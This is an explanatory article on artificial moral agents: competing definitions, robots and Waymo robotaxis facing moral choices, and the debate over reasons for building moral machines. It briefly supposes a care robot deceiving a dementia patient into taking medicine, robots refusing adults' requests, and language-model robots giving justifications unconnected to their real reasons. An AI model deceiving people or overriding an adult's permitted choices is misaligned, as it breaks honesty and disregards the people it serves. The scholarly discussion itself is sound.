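# Artificial moral agents in robots and self-driving cars: what they are, what they are for, and why human-computer interaction researchers study them

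## What counts as an artificial moral agent?

An artificial moral agent is a robot or computer program that represents moral considerations and acts on them without a person deciding at that moment. There is no agreed test for which machines qualify. Computer scientists and philosophers try to build such machines in a field called machine ethics. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, trace the field's name to a 1987 magazine article and its first collected volume to a 2005 symposium held by the AAAI, a society for artificial intelligence research. Researchers in human-computer interaction, who study how people use computers and how computers affect them, have since begun studying how people respond to these machines.

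When an elderly man refuses the heart tablets that a care robot brings him, the robot can let the matter drop, ask again in an hour, or tell the nurse. If it is only programmed to repeat the reminder twice and then call the nurse, the people who wrote that instruction made the moral decision in advance. The robot makes the moral decision itself if its program represents both the harm of a missed dose and the man's right to refuse, it works out from the facts of the situation which matters more, and it acts without anyone approving the choice.

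### Three families of moral theory

What the robot ought to do depends on the moral theory its designers start from. Philosophers commonly sort these theories into three families, and *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) uses the same families in its survey of 48 machines.

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its outcomes. In its best-known form, utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being for everyone affected. A consequentialist robot would estimate how each option is likely to affect the man's health and peace of mind, and choose the one with the best overall outcome.

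Deontology is the view that duties or rights require some acts and forbid others, whatever their outcomes. If a competent adult has a right to refuse treatment, a robot that hid the tablet in his yoghurt would wrong him even if the tablet helped his heart. Because duties can conflict, some deontologists speak of prima facie duties, each of which holds in a given case unless a weightier duty conflicts with it.

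In virtue ethics, which starts from character, the right act is the one that an honest, patient and kind person would choose in the circumstances. This gives a programmer a model to imitate rather than a sum to maximise or a list of rules.

### Moor's four levels

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor gives a widely cited classification of agents into four kinds, based on how much of the ethics is in the machine itself.

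- **Ethical-impact agents** are machines whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's examples are a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robotic camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the exploitation of children as riders.
- **Implicit ethical agents** have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. Aircraft carry devices that warn pilots of the ground or of another plane on a collision path, and a cash machine has to pay out the right amount. There are built-in vices too, as in a home computer that a virus has configured to send spam.
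- **Explicit ethical agents** identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, and can work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor's illustration is fictional: the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act.
- **Full ethical agents** make ethical judgements too, and also have consciousness, free will and intentionality, which is the capacity of mental states to be about something. Normal adult humans are the standard case.

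Moor left open whether a machine could ever reach full agency and recommended explicit agents as the target for research, so the distinction between implicit and explicit agents matters most. Formosa and Ryan's *Making Moral Machines* explains it with the cash machine and a chess program. The cash machine behaves consistently with honesty, although nothing in it represents honesty. A chess program represents the board and the legal moves, and calculates a good one. An explicit ethical agent would similarly represent a moral situation and the rules, norms or virtues that bear on it. Formosa and Ryan reserve the name "artificial moral agent" for explicit and full agents.

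The line between implicit and explicit agents is not sharp. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) presents an earlier version of the scheme, in which an explicit agent will have general principles "or at least act as if it had" them, and may sometimes differ from an implicit agent only in degree. The 2009 version omits both remarks and requires the machine to have the principles, so the right behaviour is no longer enough. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that Moor never defines "agent", so one can dispute whether even an aircraft's autopilot is one. They use the term "ethical machine" instead.

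### Definitions by conduct and by reasoning

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, do define an agent, and they do it without mentioning a mind. They begin from what they call a level of abstraction, the set of features that an observer chooses to look at when describing a system. At a given level, a system is an agent if it meets three criteria:

- interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state;
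- autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus;
- adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Morality is then defined by a threshold on the observed features. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and morally evil if any action violates it. For the care robot, an observer might record the number of reminders per day and the hours that pass before anyone hears of a missed dose, and set a limit on each. A single breach of either limit would make the robot evil, whatever its reasons. Somebody must judge where the limits should lie before the test can classify machines, so the test does not itself provide a moral standard.

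Formosa and Ryan use the same three words more loosely. They define autonomy as independence from human input in real time, and adaptability as the ability to cope with complex and novel situations. A chess program with fixed rules is adaptable in their sense because it copes with positions that nobody has played before. But an observer who can see the code would call it unadaptable by Floridi and Sanders's definition, because it never alters its own rules.

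Van Wynsberghe and Robbins, who oppose building moral machines, define artificial moral agents more narrowly, as robots that reason morally about a situation, beyond questions of safety and security, without real-time input from a user. In their view, a lift door with a sensor that stops it from closing on people is safe, and calling it moral adds nothing. They also distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home is in such a situation, and its trainers make sure it is safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. They give the similar example of Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator to signs of a heart attack. Lives depend on Corti, but it has no moral role because the operator still decides what to do.

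These definitions differ on whether a safe machine counts and on whether the machine must contain moral notions. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins by eight contributors, counts implicitly ethical machines as artificial moral agents. It therefore includes well-designed safe machines, which both van Wynsberghe and Robbins and Formosa and Ryan leave out. A definition that Reiter, Norman and colleagues, in *Artificial Moral Agents* (2025), take from an earlier survey is wider still, admitting any agent that is at least capable of avoiding immoral behaviour. Floridi and Sanders could call a program evil even if it contained no moral notion, whereas van Wynsberghe and Robbins would call the same program only dangerous.

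### The objection from consciousness

Many philosophers would reject all of these uses. Brey (2014) describes a standard conception of a moral agent as someone who can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong, whom others expect to follow moral standards, and who is responsible for the consequences of their actions. Only rational adult humans meet all of these criteria.

In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma argues that only intentional beings perform acts, so people and dogs are agents but a tree growing leaves is not. In Himma's definitions, which Tolmeijer and colleagues quote, an agent must have intentional mental states that can produce actions. A moral agent must also make free choices, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand moral rules and apply them correctly in the standard cases. Himma holds that accountability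 requires consciousness, because praising or censuring a being is rational only if it can feel something like pride or shame, however sophisticated its computations are.

The robot ethicist Amanda Sharkey reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. According to Reiter and colleagues, she holds that machines do not truly care about human lives and only decide as if they did, so their decisions cannot meaningfully be called "ethical" or "moral". On this view, the care robot may respect the man's refusal every time without caring about it.

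Machine ethicists usually define an artificial moral agent by what it does, without implying that it has an inner life or is morally responsible for its actions. Floridi and Sanders, quoted by Tolmeijer and colleagues, call an agent accountable for an outcome if it is the source of the outcome and the outcome is open to moral assessment, and responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, who build ethical machines, make the same distinction in their part of the reply by Poulsen and colleagues. For them, an ethical machine can make ethical decisions and act on them, but it lacks the qualities that make humans morally responsible. They regard this as an advantage because the blame for its misdeeds stays with its designers and builders.

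Moor also compares ethics to chess. A chess computer has neither consciousness nor free will, yet it plays well because it receives adequate information and processes it acceptably, and Moor suggests that ethics may be no different. On one common view, people need free will to resist temptation and self-interest, but engineers could build a robot that has neither. The comparison is weaker than it looks because chess has an agreed result, whereas van Wynsberghe and Robbins note that people still dispute whether a car that sacrifices its one passenger to save five strangers has made the right choice. Someone who shares Sharkey's view will also object that a good chess move is good whoever makes it, while respect for a patient consists partly in caring about him. Moor's argument does establish the more modest point that a machine without consciousness could reliably reach decisions that people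 judge acceptable.

The two camps disagree less about the facts than their language suggests. Neither holds that present machines deserve blame. They differ over whether the phrase "moral agent", which normally implies responsibility, can safely be used without that implication. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think it cannot. They cite Noel Sharkey, who called the word "moral" a linguistic "trojan horse" because it brings in human concepts that have no counterpart in the computer. Fabio Fossa, who contributed to the reply and supports research on moral machines, shares part of the worry. He thinks the choice of words often hinders the debate, and wants researchers to spell out how the meanings of "agency" and "morality" change when the words are applied to machines.

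Under the broadest definition, from Floridi and Sanders, any agent is moral if it is capable of actions that can cause moral good or evil. Readers may object that this includes simple animals and agents that nobody could hold responsible. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) reply that even rudimentary agents can harm or benefit people, that people can assess those effects, and that everyone has an interest in designing such agents well, so the definition is "best seen as stipulative". This reading makes the definition less contentious, because a stipulation only fixes how a writer will use a word for some purpose. It can be useful or misleading, but a counterexample from ordinary usage does not refute it. For the same reason, nobody can cite the definition as evidence that machines are moral agents in Himma's sense.

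### Four machines, classified

The differences are easiest to see in particular machines. In the table, "disputed" means the answer depends on an unsettled interpretation of the definition or on how an observer describes the machine.

| Machine | Moor | Floridi and Sanders | Van Wynsberghe and Robbins | Himma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle with a safety cut-out | Implicit | Not an agent | No | No |
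| Car with automatic emergency braking | Implicit | Disputed | No | No |
| Reminder robot that weighs duties | Explicit | Disputed | Yes | No |
| Robot run by a large language model | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | No |

Formosa and Ryan's example of an implicit agent is a kettle with a cut-out that opens the circuit when the kettle draws too much current. The kettle reacts to a stimulus, but it does nothing unprompted and cannot change its one rule.

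Automatic emergency braking measures the distance to an obstacle and the closing speed, and stops the car if the driver has not reacted in time. Lives depend on it and no human approves its decisions, but it represents only speeds and distances, not moral considerations, so it falls in the same category of Moor's scheme as an aircraft's collision alarm. Under Floridi and Sanders's criteria, a system with a fixed braking rule is not an agent because it lacks adaptability. A version that adjusted its braking point to the driver's habits could qualify, and an observer could then rate it good or evil by whether it ever hit a pedestrian it could have avoided.

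Formosa and Ryan describe a similar car that they classify differently, as an explicit ethical agent, though a crude one. When a crash is inevitable, it counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves into the lane with fewer, because this maximises total happiness, which its program treats as the right thing to do. But a car programmed only to minimise the number of collisions might steer in exactly the same way. The two cars differ in what the number in the program represents, which a bystander could not tell from their behaviour. Formosa and Ryan acknowledge that some marginal cases have no clear answer.

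The reminder robot is the care robot from the beginning, in the version that weighs a duty to prevent harm against a duty to respect the man's choice. It is an explicit ethical agent in Moor's scheme. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would also have to count it as a moral agent, since respecting a refusal goes beyond safety, although they would rather nobody sold it. Sharkey's objection to the word "moral" still applies. The robot's status is unclear under Floridi and Sanders's definition, even though that definition is the most generous of the four in spirit. The robot responds to the man, and its internal clock prompts it without anyone speaking, but it cannot change its own rules if the manufacturer has permanently fixed the weights of the duties. A self-tuning brake with no moral content may therefore meet the definition when this robot does not.

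A large language model is an AI model trained on text, and engineers now use such models to plan robots' actions. If the model is told that the man has refused his tablets, it may write that he is competent to decide, that one missed dose carries little risk, and that the nurse should know by noon. The robot then acts on this plan. Under Moor's 2007 wording, the robot is probably an explicit agent, since it acts as if it had principles. Formosa and Ryan also allow that a neural network trained on ethical data is potentially explicit, because it can adjust its behaviour to new situations. However, the considerations in the text may not be the ones that produced the action. Moor proposed testing a robot's competence by asking it to justify its decisions, but a language model easily produces fluent justifications, whatever the basis for its choices. These models are commonly tuned using human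 feedback, and Knoks and Slavkovik are sceptical about agents that learn this way. They write that such an agent can offer no real justification beyond the uninformative one that it maximised its reward. If they are right, the robot's explanations are not enough to determine whether it reasons morally, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins's definition gives no firm answer.

Floridi and Sanders's test gives conflicting results for the same robot for another reason. The model's internal parameters stay fixed while the robot works, so an engineer who examines them finds that it is not adaptable. A nurse who reads the conversation sees that one instruction given on Monday, still in the robot's record, changes how it treats refusals on Tuesday. At her level of description, the rules have changed and the robot is adaptable.

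All four machines fail Himma's definition, and only evidence of consciousness, intentions and free choice could alter that.

### Domain-specific and general-purpose moral agents

Explicit agents also differ in how many kinds of moral problems they can handle. Formosa and Ryan describe a range from domain-specific agents, which handle moral problems in one area, to general-purpose agents, which could act in almost any situation, including kinds nobody designed them for. Near the narrow end they place the Ethical Governor, the roboticist Ronald Arkin's software for military robots, which deals with the ethics of war and could not help a family doctor weigh a patient's privacy against a duty of care. The Andersons' program MedEthEx gives advice on medical questions of that kind. A fully general explicit agent, at the other end of the range, would do everything a full ethical agent does, but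 without consciousness.

The crude utilitarian car belongs at the narrow end, and Formosa and Ryan thought someone could probably build a very simple version already. They expected general-purpose agents to be as far off as artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do whatever humans can do cognitively. The reminder robot is also narrow. It can weigh what to do when someone refuses a tablet, but it cannot represent the question of whether to let a stranger into the flat. A robot run by a language model will produce an answer in both cases, which gives it the breadth of a general-purpose agent but does not settle whether it is an explicit agent.

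## Which robots and self-driving cars face moral choices?

A machine can face a moral choice without being an artificial moral agent. It faces one whenever it acts without a person deciding at that moment and some of its options would treat somebody worse than other options would. Many machines in use in 2026 face such choices, from vacuum cleaners to driverless taxis, but as far as their makers have disclosed, hardly any of them represent a moral consideration. The machines that do are mostly research prototypes. Reiter and colleagues note that researchers generally test these in controlled environments, away from the unexpected dilemmas of ordinary life.

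### Care robots

A robot that reminds an elderly person to eat, drink or take medicine needs some rule for how often to repeat itself and how insistent to be. Frequent reminders protect the person's health, but a competent adult may reasonably resent the nagging. The right frequency also depends on why the person hasn't acted, which the robot can rarely observe. A man who leaves his tablets on the table may have forgotten them and probably want another reminder, or he may have decided not to take them and not want one.

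The robot may also have to judge when to call for help, weighing the risk of a false alarm against the risk of delayed treatment. Suppose a woman is sitting motionless in her armchair. She may be asleep, or she may have had a stroke. If the robot alerts her daughter after twenty minutes, it will catch a stroke early, but it will also send many false alarms when the woman is only napping, and the daughter may eventually stop responding. If it waits four hours, it will let the woman sleep undisturbed, but treatment for a stroke may come too late.

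Monitoring sets safety against privacy. A camera in the bathroom would be well placed to notice a fall, but that is where most people least want one. Somebody also has to decide what happens to the recordings. Relatives may want to know how much the woman drinks, which she may prefer to keep private. The recordings also show visitors and paid carers, often without their consent.

Devices that dispense tablets, speak reminders or detect falls are on sale now. The manufacturer or the family presets the intervals and alarm thresholds, so the devices are implicit ethical agents at most. Robots that weigh a person's health against their autonomy case by case are still only in the laboratory.

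### Household robots

Even a robot vacuum cleaner faces a simple moral problem when a ladybird is in its path. A person using an ordinary vacuum cleaner can see the insect and steer around it. The robot works alone, so its program determines whether it drives on, goes around the ladybird or tries to chase it away. Sparing an insect conflicts with cleaning the floor and sometimes with the owner's wishes, since an owner who would spare a ladybird may want a spider gone.

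Robot vacuum cleaners on sale in 2026 are not built to choose between cleaning and sparing an insect, and many could not tell a ladybird from a crumb. Researchers have worked on a prototype with an added ethics module that takes animals' lives into account. Few people would be troubled by the outcome, but the example shows that a moral agent need not be sophisticated. The program needs a way to recognise an animal and a reason not to kill it that can outweigh the reason to clean.

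### Rescue robots

Suppose rescue workers send a robot into a collapsed building to bring air and water to a man whose phone signal places him in the basement. On the way, the robot detects a woman calling out from under a staircase. The robot carries supplies for one person, and the rubble has cut its radio link.

A consequentialist program would compare the two victims' chances of survival with and without help. The woman is close and certainly alive, which favours helping her. But the rescue workers may have told the man that help is coming, and they may have sent their other robots elsewhere, expecting this one to reach him. If robots drop their assignments whenever they find someone in greater need, the people coordinating the rescue can no longer rely on them when making plans, so the choice also affects other victims in the building.

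Rescue teams mostly steer their robots by remote control, so a human operator chooses between victims. Robots that make this choice on their own are limited to simulations and laboratory tests.

### Social robots with children

Some robots teach children or keep them company. An eight-year-old might tell a classroom robot that an older pupil takes her lunch money, and ask it not to tell anyone. If the robot tells the teacher, it protects the girl but breaks her trust, and she may not confide in it again. A child's wishes carry less authority than those of the man who refused his tablets, and her parents and teachers have a legitimate claim to know some of what she tells it.

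Honesty can also conflict with encouragement. A robot tutor that praises every drawing may keep a discouraged child drawing, but it does so by telling her something false.

Companies already sell talking robots and toys for children. Some run on large language models, which will reply to the girl's secret even if no one planned for it. Robots that explicitly weigh a child's trust against her safety are still being researched.

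### Military robots

An armed robot may have to decide whether to fire at a target when civilians are nearby. The target's military value and the safety of friendly soldiers count in favor of firing, while the civilians' lives and the laws of war may count against it. This case prompted some of the earliest designs in machine ethics, including Arkin's ethical governor, a research prototype. Armed forces use some weapons that can fire without a person approving each shot, such as ship-mounted guns that shoot down incoming missiles, but these follow fixed targeting criteria and do no moral reasoning.

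### Self-driving cars in service

Unlike most of the robots above, self-driving cars already operate among strangers in large numbers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was running driverless taxis in 15 US cities at the end of October 2026, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). A year earlier, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) recorded that Waymo's driving software had passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week. The fleet had grown to nearly 4,000 cars by June 2026, according to Curry's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (2026).

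The most detailed recent figures come from California, where Waymo reports its rides to the state's Public Utilities Commission. Hubbard (2026) uses this data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* to count 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. The cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state between July and September. Waymo's remote staff helped them about five times per thousand miles, so the cars handled nearly all of the driving with no person involved.

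### Routine choices on the road

Most morally relevant choices in driving are routine. A self-driving car has to choose how much room to leave when passing a cyclist on a two-lane road, how fast to drive near a school, and whether to wait behind a delivery van blocking its lane or cross a solid line to get around it. Human drivers make these choices by habit and rarely think of them as ethical.

These choices are ethical because the safest option for one person is often not the safest for another. If the car passes the cyclist with half a metre to spare, a wobble could kill her. If it moves well over the centre line, she is safer, but the car's passengers and anyone driving the other way face a higher risk of a head-on collision. If it stays behind her until the road is clear, its passengers lose time, and an impatient driver behind may be tempted to overtake both the car and the cyclist.

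| What the car does | Who benefits | Who bears more risk or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Passes a cyclist closely | Passengers, oncoming drivers | The cyclist |
| Passes over the centre line | The cyclist | Passengers, oncoming drivers |
| Slows down near a school | Children on foot | Passengers and drivers behind, who lose time |
| Crosses a solid line to pass a van | Passengers, drivers behind | Oncoming drivers, anyone hidden by the van |

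The differences in risk are tiny on a single trip, but they matter because the same software drives every car in a fleet. A human driver who leaves cyclists too little room endangers only those on her own route. If Waymo's cars passed one cyclist every ten miles, they would have passed cyclists more than three million times in California in those three months. A clearance ten centimetres too small would make no visible difference on any one street, but it could cause additional injuries over millions of passes.

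The people who carry the risk are also not always the people who gain from the trip. A taxi passenger has chosen to travel, but the trip also endangers cyclists who never agreed to it. When the car is empty, nearly all the danger falls on people outside it. Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's California miles between July and September 2026 had no rider aboard, because the cars were waiting for work or driving to a pick-up. Engineers have begun to write algorithms that distribute such risks on purpose. Cars without these algorithms still distribute risk, as a by-product of settings that somebody chose for other reasons or that the software learned from examples.

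### Unavoidable crashes

Public discussion has focused on a much rarer kind of case, the sacrificial dilemma, in which the only way to save some people is an act that kills others. In the usual version for self-driving cars, a car cannot stop in time and must hit one of two groups, such as elderly people crossing legally or a mother and two children crossing against a red light. The Moral Machine, an online survey, presented such cases to people around the world.

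A real car faces this choice only if several conditions hold at once. It must have too little road left to stop but enough grip and time to steer, and every path it could take must hit someone. Its sensors must also distinguish the people well enough for their differences to affect its decision, possibly within a fraction of a second. In many emergencies, braking hard is best for everyone.

Martins Martinho Bessa (2022), in *Empirical Essays in Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, compared the academic literature on self-driving cars with reports from the companies that make them. The trolley problem dominated the academic work. The industry reports did not address such dilemmas, although some passages hinted at concern about extreme traffic situations. The companies seemed to prefer the approach with the least legal risk, which was to obey traffic law, avoid collisions and investigate accidents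 quickly. Both groups accepted that self-driving cars will not eliminate accidents.

Cars may have a policy for such a crash even if the companies have not stated one. A car that always brakes in its lane and never swerves, for example, resolves the dilemma by protecting people outside the lane and leaving anyone in it at greater risk. That may well be a good policy, since it is predictable and does not require a computer to compare the value of lives. Such crashes are very rare, but they become more likely as fleets grow. Even so, routine choices deserve more attention, because cars already make them constantly and the harm is real.

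### Robotaxis and school buses

US drivers must usually stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on its side, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past while the signals were still on.

Waymo explained the fault in a filing to the regulator NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025 it released an update that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After the update, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo wrote that the software then "reasoned that it should proceed" to get out of the way.

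Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the company installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. The correction stops the software from prioritising clearing the way over staying still for the bus. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

In the cases Waymo describes, the car had already begun to yield to the bus, so this was not a failure of perception in the ordinary sense. The software made a factual error when it predicted that the car was in the way, and it then ranked making way above waiting. If a human driver had done the same for the same reason, we would probably say that she had her priorities wrong, because holding up a bus for a minute is a small discourtesy and driving through a group of children could kill one of them.

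Despite Waymo's choice of verb, its account gives no sign that the software reasoned about children. The software appears to have balanced two traffic behaviours, neither of which required it to represent why stopping matters. In Moor's terms, the car was an implicit ethical agent with a defect. It failed mainly at prediction and rule-following. The moral content lay in how Waymo's engineers had ranked the two rules, perhaps without foreseeing that the rules could clash in this way.

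A moral agent that gave proper weight to the children's safety might have stayed still even with the false prediction. A car with a plain rule never to move while the stop arm is out would also have stayed still. The case therefore gives some support to critics such as van Wynsberghe and Robbins, who think that many supposed needs for moral machines are needs for safe ones. It also shows that people who write a plain rule have to anticipate every other rule that might override it.

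The August update probably does not explain every incident. Atlanta's public schools had reported six cases since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). If the first case happened in May, it came three months before the update that Waymo blamed. In video of the six cases, a car crosses a double yellow line at least three times, a manoeuvre that would be sensible around a parked van on an empty road.

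An incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, two months after the correction, had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up pupils. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus while it was stopped, four of them before the Waymo car moved.

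The immediate mistake in this incident was a factual error by a person. The car would have behaved correctly if the assistant's answer had been true. The incident also complicates the idea of a machine that acts without a person deciding. The assistant only told the car what it was looking at, not to pass the bus, but that answer determined what the car did. Martins Martinho Bessa found that companies differ on how much authority to give remote operators, and this case shows why the division of labour matters. A car programmed to stay put whenever its own sensors and the assistant disagreed would have protected the children better, but it would sometimes block traffic for no reason.

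It is unclear how well the correction worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 because most of the reported incidents happened after the company said the correction was in place. Waymo replied that its cars had improved significantly around school buses and had received no citations since March.

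Meanwhile, after counting 19 violations, Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while pupils travel to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to the company, Topka (2025) asked whether Waymo had done so or planned to. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that by late January the district had counted 23 violations and was repeating its request. Whether passengers should give up morning taxis to make the school run safer is also a moral choice, and it falls to the company and the authorities because the car does not control when it operates.

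### Speed near a school

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes a collision on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car with no safety operator hit a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It was drop-off time, and there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries.

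In a statement that Blad quotes, Waymo said that the software detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also said that, according to its own model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. If these figures are right, the car responded faster than a person could have.

NHTSA opened its investigation to find out whether the car had exercised "appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. That question concerns the car's speed before the child appeared. Waymo's comparison does not address it, because it seems to put the human driver in the same place at the same speed. A careful driver who saw the double-parked cars and the crossing guard might already have slowed down.

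The earlier choice of speed matters because, by a rough calculation from Waymo's approximate figures, driving about 1 mph slower would have avoided the collision. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by a fixed amount over a given distance. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces the square by 17² − 6² = 253. A car that began braking at the same spot and equally hard would therefore have stopped before reaching the child if it had been travelling at √253 mph (about 16 mph) or less. Over 200 metres, driving at 16 mph instead of 17 would have added less than two seconds to the trip.

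That number is obvious only in hindsight. If the child had run out a little closer to the car, 16 mph would also have been too fast, but a speed of 5 mph would make the streets around a school almost useless to traffic. The posted limit sets a maximum but doesn't specify how far below it a driver should stay when children are nearby. Whoever sets the speed in the software has to decide how much to delay other people to further reduce the risk to children.

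## What do designers want from moral machines, and do their reasons hold?

Robots and self-driving cars already make choices that can hurt or wrong somebody. One way designers can respond is to build an artificial moral agent, a machine that weighs the moral considerations itself. Machine ethicists have given seven main reasons for doing so. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins examined and rejected all seven, and Formosa and Ryan answered their criticisms one by one. Writers often combine several of the reasons, arguing that robots are bound to enter homes and hospitals and can harm people there, so they must be moral. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins suspect that the combination persuades people more than any single reason could.

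### Preventing harm

According to the argument from harm, designers who want to protect people should build moral machines, because autonomous machines can injure people and a machine that recognises a moral problem and resolves it well will injure fewer of them. The roboticist Matthias Scheutz, whom van Wynsberghe and Robbins quote, calls morally competent robots "the only way to minimize human harm".

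Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that manufacturers have always dealt with dangerous products by adding safety features or by limiting where people use them. Lawn mowers have guards over their blades, and people don't use chainsaws in nurseries. They also think Scheutz's argument applies to too many machines. By that reasoning, industrial robots would need moral competence because they have killed workers, and so would an internet-connected fridge if harm includes the misuse of personal data.

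Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster only needs to be safe, but they describe three kinds of case in which safety is not enough. A robot that is merely safe would not pull a drowning person out of a river, because safety only requires it not to push anyone in. A robot triage nurse with too little medicine has to put one patient's safety ahead of another's. And a robot designed only for safety would make a patient take tablets he has refused. In such cases, they argue, a machine needs to weigh moral considerations if handing the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate.

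Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, answer that people can prevent these cases. Engineers can build a separate robot for river rescues, and legislators can require a human to make triage decisions. Requiring a human decision works in a staffed hospital but less well in a collapsed building, where a rescue robot with no radio link may find two victims and have supplies for one.

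Even in Formosa and Ryan's cases, the robot may not need to reason morally. Somebody has to make a moral choice, but the rescue service could make it beforehand by ordering its robots always to help the nearest victim. The robot would follow that order without representing anyone's welfare. Whether the argument from harm succeeds therefore depends on how much designers can decide in advance.

### Situations too complex to script

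Some machine ethicists argue that complex robots need moral competence of their own. Designers cannot foresee every situation that a robot will meet in a home or on a street, and they cannot fully predict how a complex program will behave in a new one. If no instruction fits a situation with moral stakes, these ethicists argue, the robot has to judge for itself.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that this assumes people will put unpredictable robots where they can do damage. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, but this harms no one because the program only plays Go. Robbins later developed the idea under the name "envelopment". A dishwasher washes dishes inside a closed box, so its makers need not worry about it hitting people. The equivalent for self-driving cars would be a separate zone with no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers, and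 with signs that machines can read in any weather.

Formosa and Ryan think such zones could lead to deaths, since everyone outside them would still depend on human drivers, whom they consider more dangerous. The zones also wouldn't prevent every surprise. For example, a car might break down in front of another, or an animal might get through the fence. Robotaxi companies have compromised by limiting their service to certain cities but sharing the streets with everyone else.

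Both sides accept that restricting a machine's surroundings reduces surprises but also makes the machine less useful. They disagree about whether it should handle the remaining surprises through moral reasoning or a cautious default, such as slowing down and calling for help. A default is easier to test, but it can cause harm, as when a car stops on a level crossing. Moral reasoning is more flexible, but in unforeseen situations it will also lead to conclusions that the designers did not expect. Sison and Redín object that machine ethicists cite complexity as a reason to build moral machines but do not weigh the further complexity that these machines introduce.

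People are unpredictable too, and we let them make moral decisions. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that we can assume a random stranger will not intentionally hurt us, and that society imprisons people who do serious harm.

### Public trust

Many people fear robots. If moral constraints made robots trustworthy, and people trusted them as a result, building moral machines would ease that fear and help the public accept the technology.

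Van Wynsberghe and Robbins question whether "trust" is the right word. On one philosophical account, trust differs from reliance because we feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise but only disappointed when a lift breaks down. They also ask what people are supposed to trust. Trusting the algorithm requires that outsiders can inspect it, trusting the designers requires a code of conduct, and trusting the development process requires standards and certificates like those for Fairtrade goods. A manufacturer could provide all of these without making the robot a moral agent. Acceptance would not show that a product is acceptable, since people accept phones that track them.

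In reply, Formosa and Ryan distinguish trust based on predictability from trust based on understanding why someone acts. Moral reasoning could reduce the first kind by making machines harder to predict. A simple bomb explodes when it lands, but a weapon with ethical constraints might not if it detects a child. Users might gain more of the second kind if they learned which principles a machine follows. But a care robot could conclude that it should deceive a patient with dementia to get her to take her medicine, and people who knew this would have reason to trust it less.

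Formosa and Ryan conclude that trust counts neither for nor against moral machines in general, so even by its defenders' account, the argument from trust fails as a general reason for building them. Finding out how people trust particular machines requires experiments.

### Preventing immoral use

In the film *Robot & Frank* (2012), a retired burglar persuades his care robot to help him start stealing again. Some machine ethicists conclude that robots need a moral sense of their own. They argue that people will ask robots to do wrong, and that robots able to judge these requests can refuse them and so will prevent some wrongdoing.

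Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer with cases where it is unclear what counts as misuse. In one, a woman who has been drinking runs to her car to escape a violent partner, and the car will not start because it detects alcohol on her breath. In another, an elderly person at home asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. Refusing might protect the person's health or other people's lives, but it also takes a decision away from an adult.

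Formosa and Ryan think the first case supports their side, because a moral agent could at least try to judge whether the woman should drive, while an ordinary alcohol lock cannot consider her reasons. They say a relative would usually pour the wine, because adults are allowed to make unhealthy choices, and that a robot that weighs health against autonomy could reach the same decision.

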